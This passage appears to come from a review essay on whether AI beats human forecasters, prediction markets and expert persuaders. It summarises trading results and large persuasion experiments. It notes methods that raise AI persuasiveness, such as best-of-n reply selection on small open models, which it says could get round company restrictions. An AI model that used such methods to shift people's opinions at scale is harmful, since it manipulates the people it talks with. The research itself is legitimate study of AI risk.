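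Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a threshold for each rank, which is lower when there are more tests. With 527 tests and a 5% limit, one result could pass alone only if its p-value were below about 0.0001, and two could pass together only if both p-values were below about 0.0002. Cassi's p-value was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017, both above these thresholds.

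Dominus argues that these two results can also be read without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters before the reanalysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference group from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute highlighted Cassi's system in July for overtaking the superforecasters on market questions, and much of the data behind that choice was also used to test the system. Cassi's lead over the market was larger than the superforecasters', but luck may have played a bigger part in Cassi's selection.

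Dominus writes under a pseudonym but has published the code, and the description of how market questions are scored matches the institute's. Some of the 442 entries may have been as good as the price they were shown, although Dominus says they did worse. The test compared them with the price on the day forecasts were due, which is about ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084 for the older price. Anyone who copied the older price would score about 0.008 worse than the newer one.

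Good Judgment complained that nobody had explored whether the top systems were simply collecting market prices. Cassi's system searches for current information, so it could have found a newer price than the one it was given. But copying the price on the due date would have scored 72.3 on the Brier Index, and Cassi scored 76.6, so copying a single price can't explain its whole score. The system might have combined prices from several markets, found information that traders had missed, or been lucky.

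### Whether AI can improve a price

An AI system's forecasts can be less accurate than market prices and still contain useful information that the prices lack. They do if combining the forecasts with the prices gives more accurate forecasts than the prices alone.

Vaticinus Research (2026), a group that builds forecasting systems, ran this test in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, using 370,972 forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The group fitted a formula that predicts outcomes from the market price, then added a forecaster's probability to the formula. Adding a typical leading model's forecasts raised the probability the formula gave to what actually happened by only about 0.1%, compared with nearly 10% for a superforecaster's. The models' contribution did not grow between 2024 and 2026, even though the models became much more capable.

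Easier questions don't explain the superforecasters' advantage. On the 56 market questions that they had answered, the models of the day added nothing, while the superforecasters' contribution stayed almost as large. But the superforecasters' result comes from one round in 2024, and part of it may reflect newer information. Vaticinus Research gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 on their questions, compared with 0.100 in Dominus's reanalysis, most likely because Vaticinus used the older price. If so, more than half of the superforecasters' apparent lead over the market disappears when they are compared with the price on the due date.

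Limited access to information probably also explains some of the models' poor results. Most of them answered from a basic prompt and couldn't search for news, whereas the superforecasters could look things up. A model without recent information probably couldn't often correct traders who had it. Systems from outside teams, many of which do their own research, added about three times as much as the basic models, but this was still very little and fell almost to zero when their best round was excluded. The study is good evidence that a larger model alone doesn't beat the market, but weaker evidence about a system built to do research.

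Even models without search can sometimes improve on forecasts from other sources when combined with them. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) combined four fairly old, freely downloadable models with forecasts from markets, groups of people and statistical formulas. The best model's error was 25% higher than that of these outside forecasts. But a combination of all the sources, with weights fitted to earlier questions, had an error 3.35% lower than the outside forecasts alone (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

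As with human and AI forecasts, the gain from combining a model's forecast with the market price depends on how their errors are related. Combining them helps only if the model's forecast tends to be below the price when the price is too high and above it when the price is too low. If the model's disagreements with the market were unrelated to the market's errors, giving the model any weight would make the combined forecast worse than the price alone.

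Showing the model the outside forecast first roughly halved the benefit of combining the two forecasts, presumably because the model moved towards the outside forecast and had less independent information to add. Tiwari and colleagues also found that the models made larger corrections to markets with few traders and to small forecasting groups, which makes sense because a small group is more likely to have missed something. However, they tested the models on past events. Each question came at least a month after the official end of the model's training data, but they acknowledge that this can't completely rule out leakage.

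Other attempts to improve on prices have had mixed results. Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster was less accurate than prices on busy markets, but its forecasts and the prices combined were more accurate than the prices alone. Its live test, on 64 questions, was too small to show whether it could beat a market on its own. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports that a cautious mix of AI forecasts and prices consistently beat the price on "mention markets", where people bet on the words that companies will use in calls with investors. Language models are good at predicting words, which may be why the mix did better there than on the wider range of questions in *ForecastGym*.

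### The Federal Reserve test

The Financial Times tested an AI system on past US Federal Reserve decisions and tried to keep it from knowing later events. The AI did about as well as the market. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper concluded that the AI lacked the judgment to spot the market's mistakes.

The AI's reliance on market prices supports that conclusion. Before the September 2025 meeting, for example, it listed Polymarket and a tool that estimates the chance of a rate change from futures prices as its starting points. A system that starts from market prices and seldom moves far from them will usually be about as accurate as the market. The tie shows that the AI's adjustments didn't make the forecasts worse, but it gives little idea of how well the AI would forecast without market prices.

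It is also hard to show an advantage over the market on the Federal Reserve's rate decisions. The Fed makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so a test that began in November 2024 covered only about 14. Officials usually signal their decisions in advance. *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports a study in which Kalshi's market had not missed one, which presumably means that the outcome with the highest price always happened. If so, a forecaster can beat the market only by being more confident in the same answer or by reaching it earlier.

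Superforecasters seem to have forecast better than market prices. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* summarizes an earlier Financial Times analysis in which they were 30% more accurate on average than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. The company, which sells their forecasts, also points to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. Futures prices swung sharply towards an end to rate rises, while its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. This is a single episode chosen by the company, but it is a good example of what an AI would have to do to show that it could forecast better than the market.

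### Why accuracy and profit come apart

Trading profits are an unreliable test of whether a forecaster knows more than the market. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an accurate forecaster can lose money and an inaccurate one can make it.

A forecaster can make money in a prediction market even when its forecasts are less accurate than the market's prices. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, and the event's true probability is 60%. A forecaster who gives the event a 90% chance is off by 30 percentage points, while the market is off by 10. But the forecaster would still profit by buying the contract, which is worth 60 cents on average.

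There is a general rule behind this. Let *p* be the true probability, *f* the forecast and *c* the price. One strategy that Gu and colleagues derive is to bet in proportion to the disagreement between the forecast and the price. A trader who buys 2(*f* − *c*) contracts, or bets against the event when this number is negative, can expect to make, before fees,

expected profit = 2(*f* − *c*)(*p* − *c*) = [(*c* − *p*)² − (*f* − *p*)²] + (*f* − *c*)².

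The part in square brackets is the forecaster's lead over the market in expected Brier score. The rest is the squared disagreement, which is never negative. A forecaster more accurate than the market can therefore always expect a profit from this strategy. A less accurate forecaster can also expect a profit if the disagreement is large enough. In the example, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.08 worse than the market's, but the squared disagreement is 0.16, so the expected profit is 8 cents.

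With other betting strategies, a forecaster can be more accurate than the market and still lose money on average. In one example, the market gives three possible outcomes chances of 10%, 89% and 1%, while a forecaster gives them 61%, 39% and 0%. The true chances are 5%, 10% and 85%. Both are badly wrong, but the forecaster is slightly closer overall. If the forecaster bets only on the first outcome, where the disagreement is largest, each contract costs 10 cents and is worth 5 cents on average.

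Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices make profits harder still. Gu and colleagues describe an AI leaderboard on which every system lost money when its forecasts were traded on, even though several were more accurate than the market. They also had an AI system trade real money on Kalshi for a month using their own strategy, and they describe the return as very encouraging. However, a month is a short test, and Kagan works for Kalshi's research arm.

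### Six models with $10,000 each

In the best public record of ordinary models trading for themselves, every model lost money. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web and keep notes, and they made decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. Their losses ranged from 16.0% to 30.8%.

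Trading costs probably explain part of this. A contract bought for 50 cents might sell for only 48 immediately afterward, a 4% loss, and the six models made 2,916 trades in total. But trading costs can't explain all of it, because the model that made the fewest trades, 129, lost the most. Zhang and colleagues found that results depended mainly on whether a model's first bet on a market was right, and that doing more research didn't help.

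The same models also traded on Polymarket for the last four weeks and lost much less, 1.1% on average. They could choose from every market on Polymarket, but on Kalshi they were limited to a fixed list of 29 series of markets. Being free to avoid unpromising bets may have helped. They also traded less on Polymarket, and one model never traded, which held the average loss down.

These results show that a leading model from late 2025 with simple instructions couldn't make money on its own. They are weaker evidence about specialised systems, which by then were forecasting much better in Metaculus's contests than models given simple prompts.

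### From $35 to nearly $2 million

The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. Hindustan Times puts the final sum at $1.94 million and calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Summer co-founded Preseen, whose bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup.

Such a return doesn't require extraordinary forecasts. Multiplying money by about 55,000 in seven months takes growth of roughly 5% a day. A program could achieve that by making 100 bets a day, each staking 1% of its money and earning an average profit of 5% on the stake. At that rate, $35 would grow to more than $1 million in seven months. A person with the same judgment who had time for only two such bets a day would finish with about $43.

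Scott Alexander gives much the same explanation on Astral Codex Ten. Plenty of people can beat prediction markets, but they may need hours to find and value a mispriced contract, and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. AI can search hundreds of markets a week. When Alexander asked whether the feat could be repeated, the trader said no, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits on Kalshi and similar systems were now competing for the rest.

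That answer suggests that many of the profits came from pricing mistakes in neglected markets, which fits Tiwari and colleagues' finding that models add more where fewer people trade. Identifying those mistakes would be a real advantage over the market price, but it wouldn't show that the AI could out-forecast a trained team that had studied the same question.

But speed can also give a forecaster better information. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, describes its bot reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checking Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He estimates that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. A person could in principle find the same facts, but if nobody has the time, the AI's forecast will contain information that the market price doesn't reflect.

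Luck is another possible explanation. Someone who started with $35 and won 16 fair double-or-nothing bets in a row would have about $2.3 million. The chance of this is one in 65,536, so if a million people tried it, about 15 would succeed. Luck on that scale would be very unlikely if Preseen's profit came from thousands of separate bets, but much more plausible if most of it came from a handful of large ones. A complete list of the trades would show which was the case.

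These profits are hard to interpret because of how people hear about them. Alexander met the trader at an annual prediction-market conference, along with a founder who said his company's AI was beating the stock market by 25%. People whose bots lost their savings have less reason to attend such events, and start-ups that lost money have good reason not to mention it. Zhang and colleagues chose the models in advance and reported all six results, so the losses they reported are more informative in this respect.

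FutureSearch's trading is easier to judge because it began with a substantial sum. Hindustan Times reported in September that the $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi had gained 6% since June. That would be a good return if it continued, but one portfolio over about three months is too little evidence to distinguish skill from luck.

Future comparisons with the market will be harder to interpret. Preseen's other co-founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, told The Straits Times that AI systems would soon dominate these exchanges. If he is right, prices will increasingly reflect the forecasts of other AI systems. An AI might then be much better than any human team and still only match the market, and beating the market would mainly show that it was better than other AI systems.

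## AI against expert persuaders in controlled experiments

Persuasion has no benchmark like the market prices used to judge forecasts, so researchers test AI directly against skilled people. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, early systems could not match the rhetoric of the professional debaters they faced. The best known of these systems was IBM's Project Debater, which its developers described in *Nature* in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

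GPT-4 later did better against ordinary people. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 participants held short online debates with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents could see sociodemographic details about the participant. With those details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties, which corresponds to 81% higher odds that a participant would end up agreeing more (odds of 1.81 to 1).

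Results against experienced persuaders were closer. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim et al., 2025) found, in an experiment with 4,955 people, that messages GPT-4 wrote in the voice of US political parties moved opinion about as much as messages from human experts. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg et al., 2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion. Five people rated each debate without knowing who had taken part. The model won 51.2% of the time, which is too close to half to show that either side was better, and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score. It scored higher than the humans on clarity and confidence and equalled them on convincingness and evidence.

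*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) reports that debate coaches preferred the cases built by an AI system called DeepDebater, though a coach can prefer a case without being persuaded by it. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), a review for the research organisation Forethought, cites a 2025 analysis of seven early studies that found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

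### The 2026 experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues then ran much larger contests with better models and stronger opponents. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations across four experiments. The first three measured opinions and the fourth measured donations. The AI persuaders included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the opinion experiments, the researchers instructed all of them to focus on giving information.

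The ten policies included keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and returning museum objects to other countries. Each statement named a drawback, such as lost tourism income. The debaters chose the policies by voting for those they expected to argue best, and every other group had to use the same ten.

The table shows how each group prepared and how far it moved opinion on the 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. The last column gives AI's lead, with its 95% confidence interval.

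| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice; 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice; 8 paid hours of research; 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

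The best performers won prizes on top of their hourly pay. The debaters and tournament winners also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI. The debaters' bonus averaged about £8.50, which implies that they were a little more than half as persuasive as the AI.

AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters is based on its average across all three opinion experiments. In the debaters' own experiment, the AI systems led by 6.0 points. This comparison is more direct because both groups were persuading people from the same pool over the same period.

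Either figure is large compared with differences in persuasiveness between people. The elite debaters, who had years of competitive experience, beat untrained online workers by 3.6 points, which is less than AI's lead over the debaters.

AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially favoured the policy less. It was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of starting opinions and 3.7 points for someone three-quarters of the way up. This may be partly because people who already agreed had less room to move.

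In the first two experiments, slightly more people dropped out of conversations with human persuaders than with AI. This could have distorted the comparison if the people who left were unusually easy or hard to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the results under unfavourable assumptions about the dropouts, and AI was still more persuasive.

### Whether any individual beat the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect, because an average can hide a few brilliant persuaders. The highest of their 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below AI's average of 13.9 points in the first two experiments. Some debaters had two estimates, one from before coaching and one from after.

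These estimates can't rule out a rare exceptional persuader. Each debater held only about 18 scored conversations in the first experiment, so luck could easily make an average persuader look outstanding. The statistical model allows for this by pulling each person's estimate towards their group's average, which would also make a truly outstanding persuader look more ordinary.

Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates passed the usual test for beating AI. If everyone had been exactly as good as AI, about 16 would have passed by luck. The researchers estimated a less than 0.1% chance that a new person from any of these groups would be better than AI. This estimate assumes persuasive skill follows a bell curve, and it doesn't apply to groups they never recruited, such as trial lawyers or senior politicians.

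### Coaching the debaters

Go players improved after studying the programs that had beaten them, and Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to know whether persuaders could do the same. They invited the debaters back, and 43 spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them talk to the AI and read its instructions. They could also see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

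This was the first time the debaters had received feedback on how persuasive they were. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and contained 54% more checkable claims. They also became 1.0 point more persuasive, but the confidence interval ran from −0.5 to 2.5, so the improvement may have been due to chance. AI was still 4.1 points ahead of them.

Even the top of that interval is much smaller than the gap. But eight hours is not much training for a champion debater, and someone who practised with the tool for months might improve more. Another explanation is that the debaters understood what the AI was doing but couldn't type fast enough to copy it.

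### Slowing the AI down

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To find out how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before replying and wrote about 51 words.

The models only loosely followed instructions about length, so the researchers changed the requested length every day to make up for earlier errors. For example, if a model had averaged 57 words by the halfway point, they would ask for 45 from then on to bring the final average to 51.

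The constrained AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). That interval is narrow enough to show a match if a difference of 1.7 points is negligible. Without the constraints, the same models were 4.2 points more persuasive.

The result shows that length and speed together gave AI its lead over the coached debaters. The researchers changed both at once, so we can't tell which mattered more. Without either advantage, AI still matched the best human group in the study.

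Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* presents slower, shorter replies as a safeguard that AI companies and regulators could adopt. That could work for public chatbots, but a campaign running its own copy of a freely available model would have little reason to slow it down.

### Whether facts explain the lead

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive because it gives people more information. They used software to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. AI made about 37 at full speed and about 12 when constrained. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more claims, but this was an increase of only 1.6, which implies that they went from about three claims to between four and five.

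The number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect between the groups of human and AI persuaders (R² = 0.89). Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference between AI and people.

People's ratings of their partners are consistent with this finding. Constraining the AI lowered its ratings for strength of argument and for how much people learned by about 12 points each. Its ratings for enjoyment and for making people feel understood fell by only six or seven points, and people found the constrained AI more humanlike.

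These results don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because the researchers didn't vary the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. Longer replies contain more claims, but also more explanation and more answers to objections. The debaters also had more practice and preparation than the ordinary workers, so they might have persuaded people by arguing better and cited more facts as a by-product. An R² calculated from a small number of group averages can also be very high even if the number of claims predicts the outcome of any single conversation poorly.

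The constrained AI does not fit the theory well. It made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. If the effect rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of claims, from the uncoached debaters (three claims, 8.3 points) to the full-speed AI (37 claims, 13.9 points), 12 claims would have an effect of about 11.4 points. The constrained AI made 12 claims and had an effect of a little under 10 points. Either extra claims matter less than this calculation assumes, or the coached debaters made up for having fewer, perhaps by choosing them better.

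Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so more claims did not always mean better information.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) supports the idea that AI persuades through the amount of information it provides. In one experiment on real persuasion, OpenAI's o3 succeeded 66% of the time and human persuaders 45%. The model did this by giving people large amounts of information, without working out what they didn't know. The same approach failed against a program that responded only to specific facts and could penalise irrelevant ones, whereas people were more tolerant of facts they didn't need.

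### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment tested whether AI's advantage in changing opinions extended to behaviour, by measuring whether AI could raise more money than professionals. This was uncertain because earlier work by several of the same researchers had found that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action.

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm, and chose Save the Children because the firm knew it well. Its team had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments. The researchers told it to explain what a donation would achieve in practice. After a conversation of about ten minutes, people could give away any part of a £1 bonus.

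AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, or about 21 pence per person, while the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported effects of 17.2 and 6.4 points. In that analysis, the share of people who gave anything was 6 points higher with AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among donors was about 13 pence higher.

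The finding is often summarised as AI being about three times as effective, but that ratio is very uncertain because its denominator, the canvassers' effect, could be close to zero. The confidence interval for that effect ran from 0 to 12.8 points in the first version. The difference in pence is more reliable, and it clearly favours AI.

People also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques in the questionnaire, although the researchers had told it to use only one. The AI may have used the others anyway, or people who enjoyed the conversation may have given high marks for everything. In the second case, we can learn little from the ratings about how the AI raised the money.

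*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar advantage for written appeals. In both of its experiments, people divided bonus money between charities and gave more in response to appeals written by AI than to those written by people.

Linch thinks Hackenburg and colleagues substantially overstate the donation result, because giving away a fraction of a pound may have little in common with real decisions about charity. This is a fair objection to the broader conclusion, since people who have just earned an unexpected £1 may part with it easily, whereas street canvassers usually want a donor's bank details. But the stakes were equally low whether the AI or a canvasser was asking, so they don't explain why the AI raised so much more.

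### What remained months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back, a median of ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. AI's effect on their opinions had fallen by about 85%, from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially.

If the debaters' effect shrank in the same proportion as AI's, AI's lead over them would have fallen from 4.6 points to about 0.7, which would rarely matter. By comparison, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. The two studies used different models and issues, but both suggest that most of the change fades within weeks or months.

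Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Whether they had talked to a persuader made no detectable difference to how much of it they donated.

Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up, which covered only participants who chose to answer. Still, the fading is too large to dismiss. How much it matters depends on the purpose. A charity keeps a donation even if the donor's enthusiasm passes, and a campaign needs a voter's support only until polling day. Changing someone's outlook permanently would probably take repeated conversations, and the researchers don't know whether the effects of those conversations would add up.

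### How far the results apply

No other team appears to have repeated the contest with expert persuaders. The closest independent evidence is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which asked people difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then had an adviser argue for one of the answers. People relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants with no special skill, so the study supports AI's lead over ordinary people but doesn't test whether it also leads experts.

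Outsiders can check the 2026 statistics because Hackenburg and colleagues published their data and code. But they released only 24 example conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, doesn't allow them to share the rest, partly because someone could use the conversations to train more persuasive AI. Critics therefore can't read through the debaters' conversations to see where the debaters went wrong.

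Some of the rules put human persuaders at a disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could submit text written by AI, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. With three weeks' notice, a debater could have written several paragraphs on every common objection to the ten policies, and pasting them in would have removed much of AI's advantage in speed and length.

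Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows for teams of people with simple automated tools. Three debaters writing together with a file of prepared answers would qualify. The experiments show that AI beats individual experts who have to compose every message from scratch, but nobody has tested it against a well-organised team with notes.

The conversations were also all in writing, which suits AI. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so in the 95 seconds that a debater took to type 54 words, they could have said nearly 240. An AI system speaking aloud would have to slow down so the listener could follow, and would lose most of its advantage in volume, although it might still fit more facts into each sentence. Speech would also let a human persuader use tone of voice and, in person, facial expressions. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that found political videos only slightly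 more persuasive than text.

The persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's lead may not hold against persuaders whom the listener already knows and trusts. A doctor or an old friend starts with credibility that an AI can't quickly match by presenting more facts.

Participants also didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Telling them might not help much, since earlier research found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Telling people what the AI is trying to do may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade reduced its effect. The same warning might reduce a human persuader's effect just as much.

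Finally, the participants were volunteers paid about £12 an hour for their attention. The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, points out that 14 minutes of sincere engagement may be far more than most of us give to opposing views in daily life. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Both points suggest that the effects would be smaller outside the laboratory, but they give less reason to doubt that AI is better than people at persuading someone who is already listening, since human persuaders need attention too.

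### Whether speed counts as skill

One could argue that the AI wasn't better at persuasion and only typed faster. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* (December 2025) takes a similar view of earlier experiments. It argues that language models persuade with evidence and argument, as people do, and that only their ability to hold such conversations on a large scale is new. On this view, the tie with the constrained AI shows that the AI has no special insight into how to change people's minds.

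Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, draws the opposite conclusion from the same tie. He calls the results definitive and describes the limits on the AI as artificial. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the model that performed best, but his point about the limits doesn't depend on his affiliation, because someone using AI to win an argument by text message would not choose to make it wait 90 seconds before answering.

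Clark's reading seems better for judging what AI can do, because the 2025 prediction was about whether AI would outperform trained people, and speed is part of performance. Writing that much also took more than fast typing. The AI had to produce relevant facts about ten policies and fit them to each person's objections, and a debater who typed faster would still need time to think of what to write.

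If AI's lead comes from delivering information quickly, it should be largest in written exchanges about policies that people know little about. It should be smaller where people already know the facts but resist out of distrust or because they would lose something by agreeing. In these experiments, AI's lead was indeed larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4 among those who knew more.

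Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this and keep part of their theory. The constrained AI's tie with the debaters fits their idea that machines outperform people where speed matters, as in chess. But it also suggests that they misclassified at least one kind of persuasion, because speed helps a great deal in a written conversation with a stranger.

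## What makes AI persuasive and whether it will become more so

If AI persuades people better than experts do mainly because it delivers information quickly, its lead could grow as developers build better models, or stop growing once listeners can't take in any more. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) is the largest study of what makes a model persuasive. Hackenburg and a team from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although people could leave after two turns and still be paid.

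The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the person, so they could estimate how much each one mattered. The table gives the gains in points on the 100-point opinion scale.

| Change | Effect before | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing to train the model | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 8.6 | 3.5 |
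| Picking the most persuasive reply, freely downloadable models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Giving the model personal details | 8.5 | 0.4 |

### What more computing buys

The largest model in the study took roughly 64,000 times as much computing to train as the smallest. Across all of them, persuasion rose with the logarithm of computing:

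predicted effect = 10.6 + 1.59 × log₁₀(*k*),

where *k* is how many times more computing a model uses than the leading models of early 2025. Ten times more computing gives a predicted effect of 12.2 points, a hundred times gives 13.8 and a thousand times gives 15.4. Doubling it adds only half a point.

Each gain of 1.6 points therefore costs ten times as much as the one before. If a training run costs $100 million, the next 1.6 points would cost an extra $900 million, and the 1.6 after that an extra $9 billion. A developer would need nearly 800 times as much computing power to add another 4.6 points, which was AI's lead over elite debaters in 2026.

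Even this may be optimistic. The clearest evidence comes from models that the researchers gave identical chat training, which gained 1.8 points per tenfold increase in computing. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, the gain was only 0.3 points and could have been zero. The two versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by more than the formula predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained them, so outsiders can't tell which change made the newer one more persuasive.

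In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested 720 messages from 24 models on 25,982 people. They found that increasing model size brought sharply diminishing returns in how persuasive a single message was. Larger models seemed to do better only because they wrote coherently and stayed on topic. Once a model does both reliably, making it larger should add little to the persuasiveness of a single message.

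### Picking the most persuasive reply

The *Science* team also trained models specifically to persuade. They first had models imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This added only 0.3 points, which could have been chance.

A second method worked better. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations for which they knew how far the person's opinion had moved. It learned to predict, from any point in a conversation, how persuaded the person would end up. At each turn, the model talking to the person then wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw only the one the trained copy scored highest.

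Suppose someone objects that a higher state pension would cost too much. One possible reply gives the cost as a share of government spending, another expresses sympathy, and a third describes a struggling pensioner. If the predicted final agreement for these replies is 52, 49 and 50 respectively, the person gets the reply about spending because its predicted agreement is highest.

This works only if the replies differ. If their predicted effects follow a bell curve, the best of 12 will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 about 1.9, so writing more replies soon adds little. The researchers suspect that commercial models gained so little because their replies vary less.

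The method raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a persuasive system and avoid any restrictions that a large company places on its models.

### Instructions and personal tailoring

Telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than any other instruction. Some well-known techniques did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. These included appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which a persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing. The researchers caution that these techniques may still work for human persuaders, perhaps because people find AI less empathetic.

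Personal details made little difference to persuasion, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. Depending on the experiment, the models or the scoring system received the person's starting opinion and reasons, and sometimes also their age, party and other details.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nevertheless calls personalisation a decisive factor, because GPT-4 with personal details had 81% higher odds of persuading people than human opponents without those details in the 2025 debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues. But that figure combines the effect of personalisation with the difference between AI and people, so it can't show that personalisation was decisive.

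Other results are mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that several large studies found tailoring worked little better than a strong general instruction. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tailored charity appeals raised more than generic ones in one of two experiments, and appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. A model already responds to whatever the person says in a conversation, which may be why knowing their age adds little.

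The *Science* study also estimated the effect of combining the best model, training, instructions and tailoring at 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. Among people who had disagreed at the start, the estimate was about 26 points.

### Whether newer models persuade more

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four models in August 2025 and four in November, on 19,145 people in total. The topics were a $15 minimum wage in the United States and cheaper college tuition for immigrants in the country illegally. The study measured the change in the share of people who took the model's side, so its figures aren't comparable with those on the 100-point scale.

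The November test was harder than the August one because the models always argued against the person's existing view. Grok 4 was in both tests, and its effect fell from about 16 points to 12. Claude Sonnet 4 won over about 19% of people in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over about the same share in November, but comparing each model's lead over Grok 4 in the same test is a fairer measure of progress.

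| Models | Lead when told only to persuade | Lead when told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | 3.7, then 7.0 | 3.6, then 6.6 |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | 2.3, then 10.0 | −2.9, then −2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 1.6, then 5.5 | 2.6, then −0.1 |

All three companies' newer models extended their lead when given the simple instruction, but only Claude did when instructed to use facts. No single entry is reliable, because the margins of error are several points wide and Grok 4 may have responded differently from the others to the change of design. Together, the entries suggest that models were still becoming more persuasive in late 2025, but not under every instruction.

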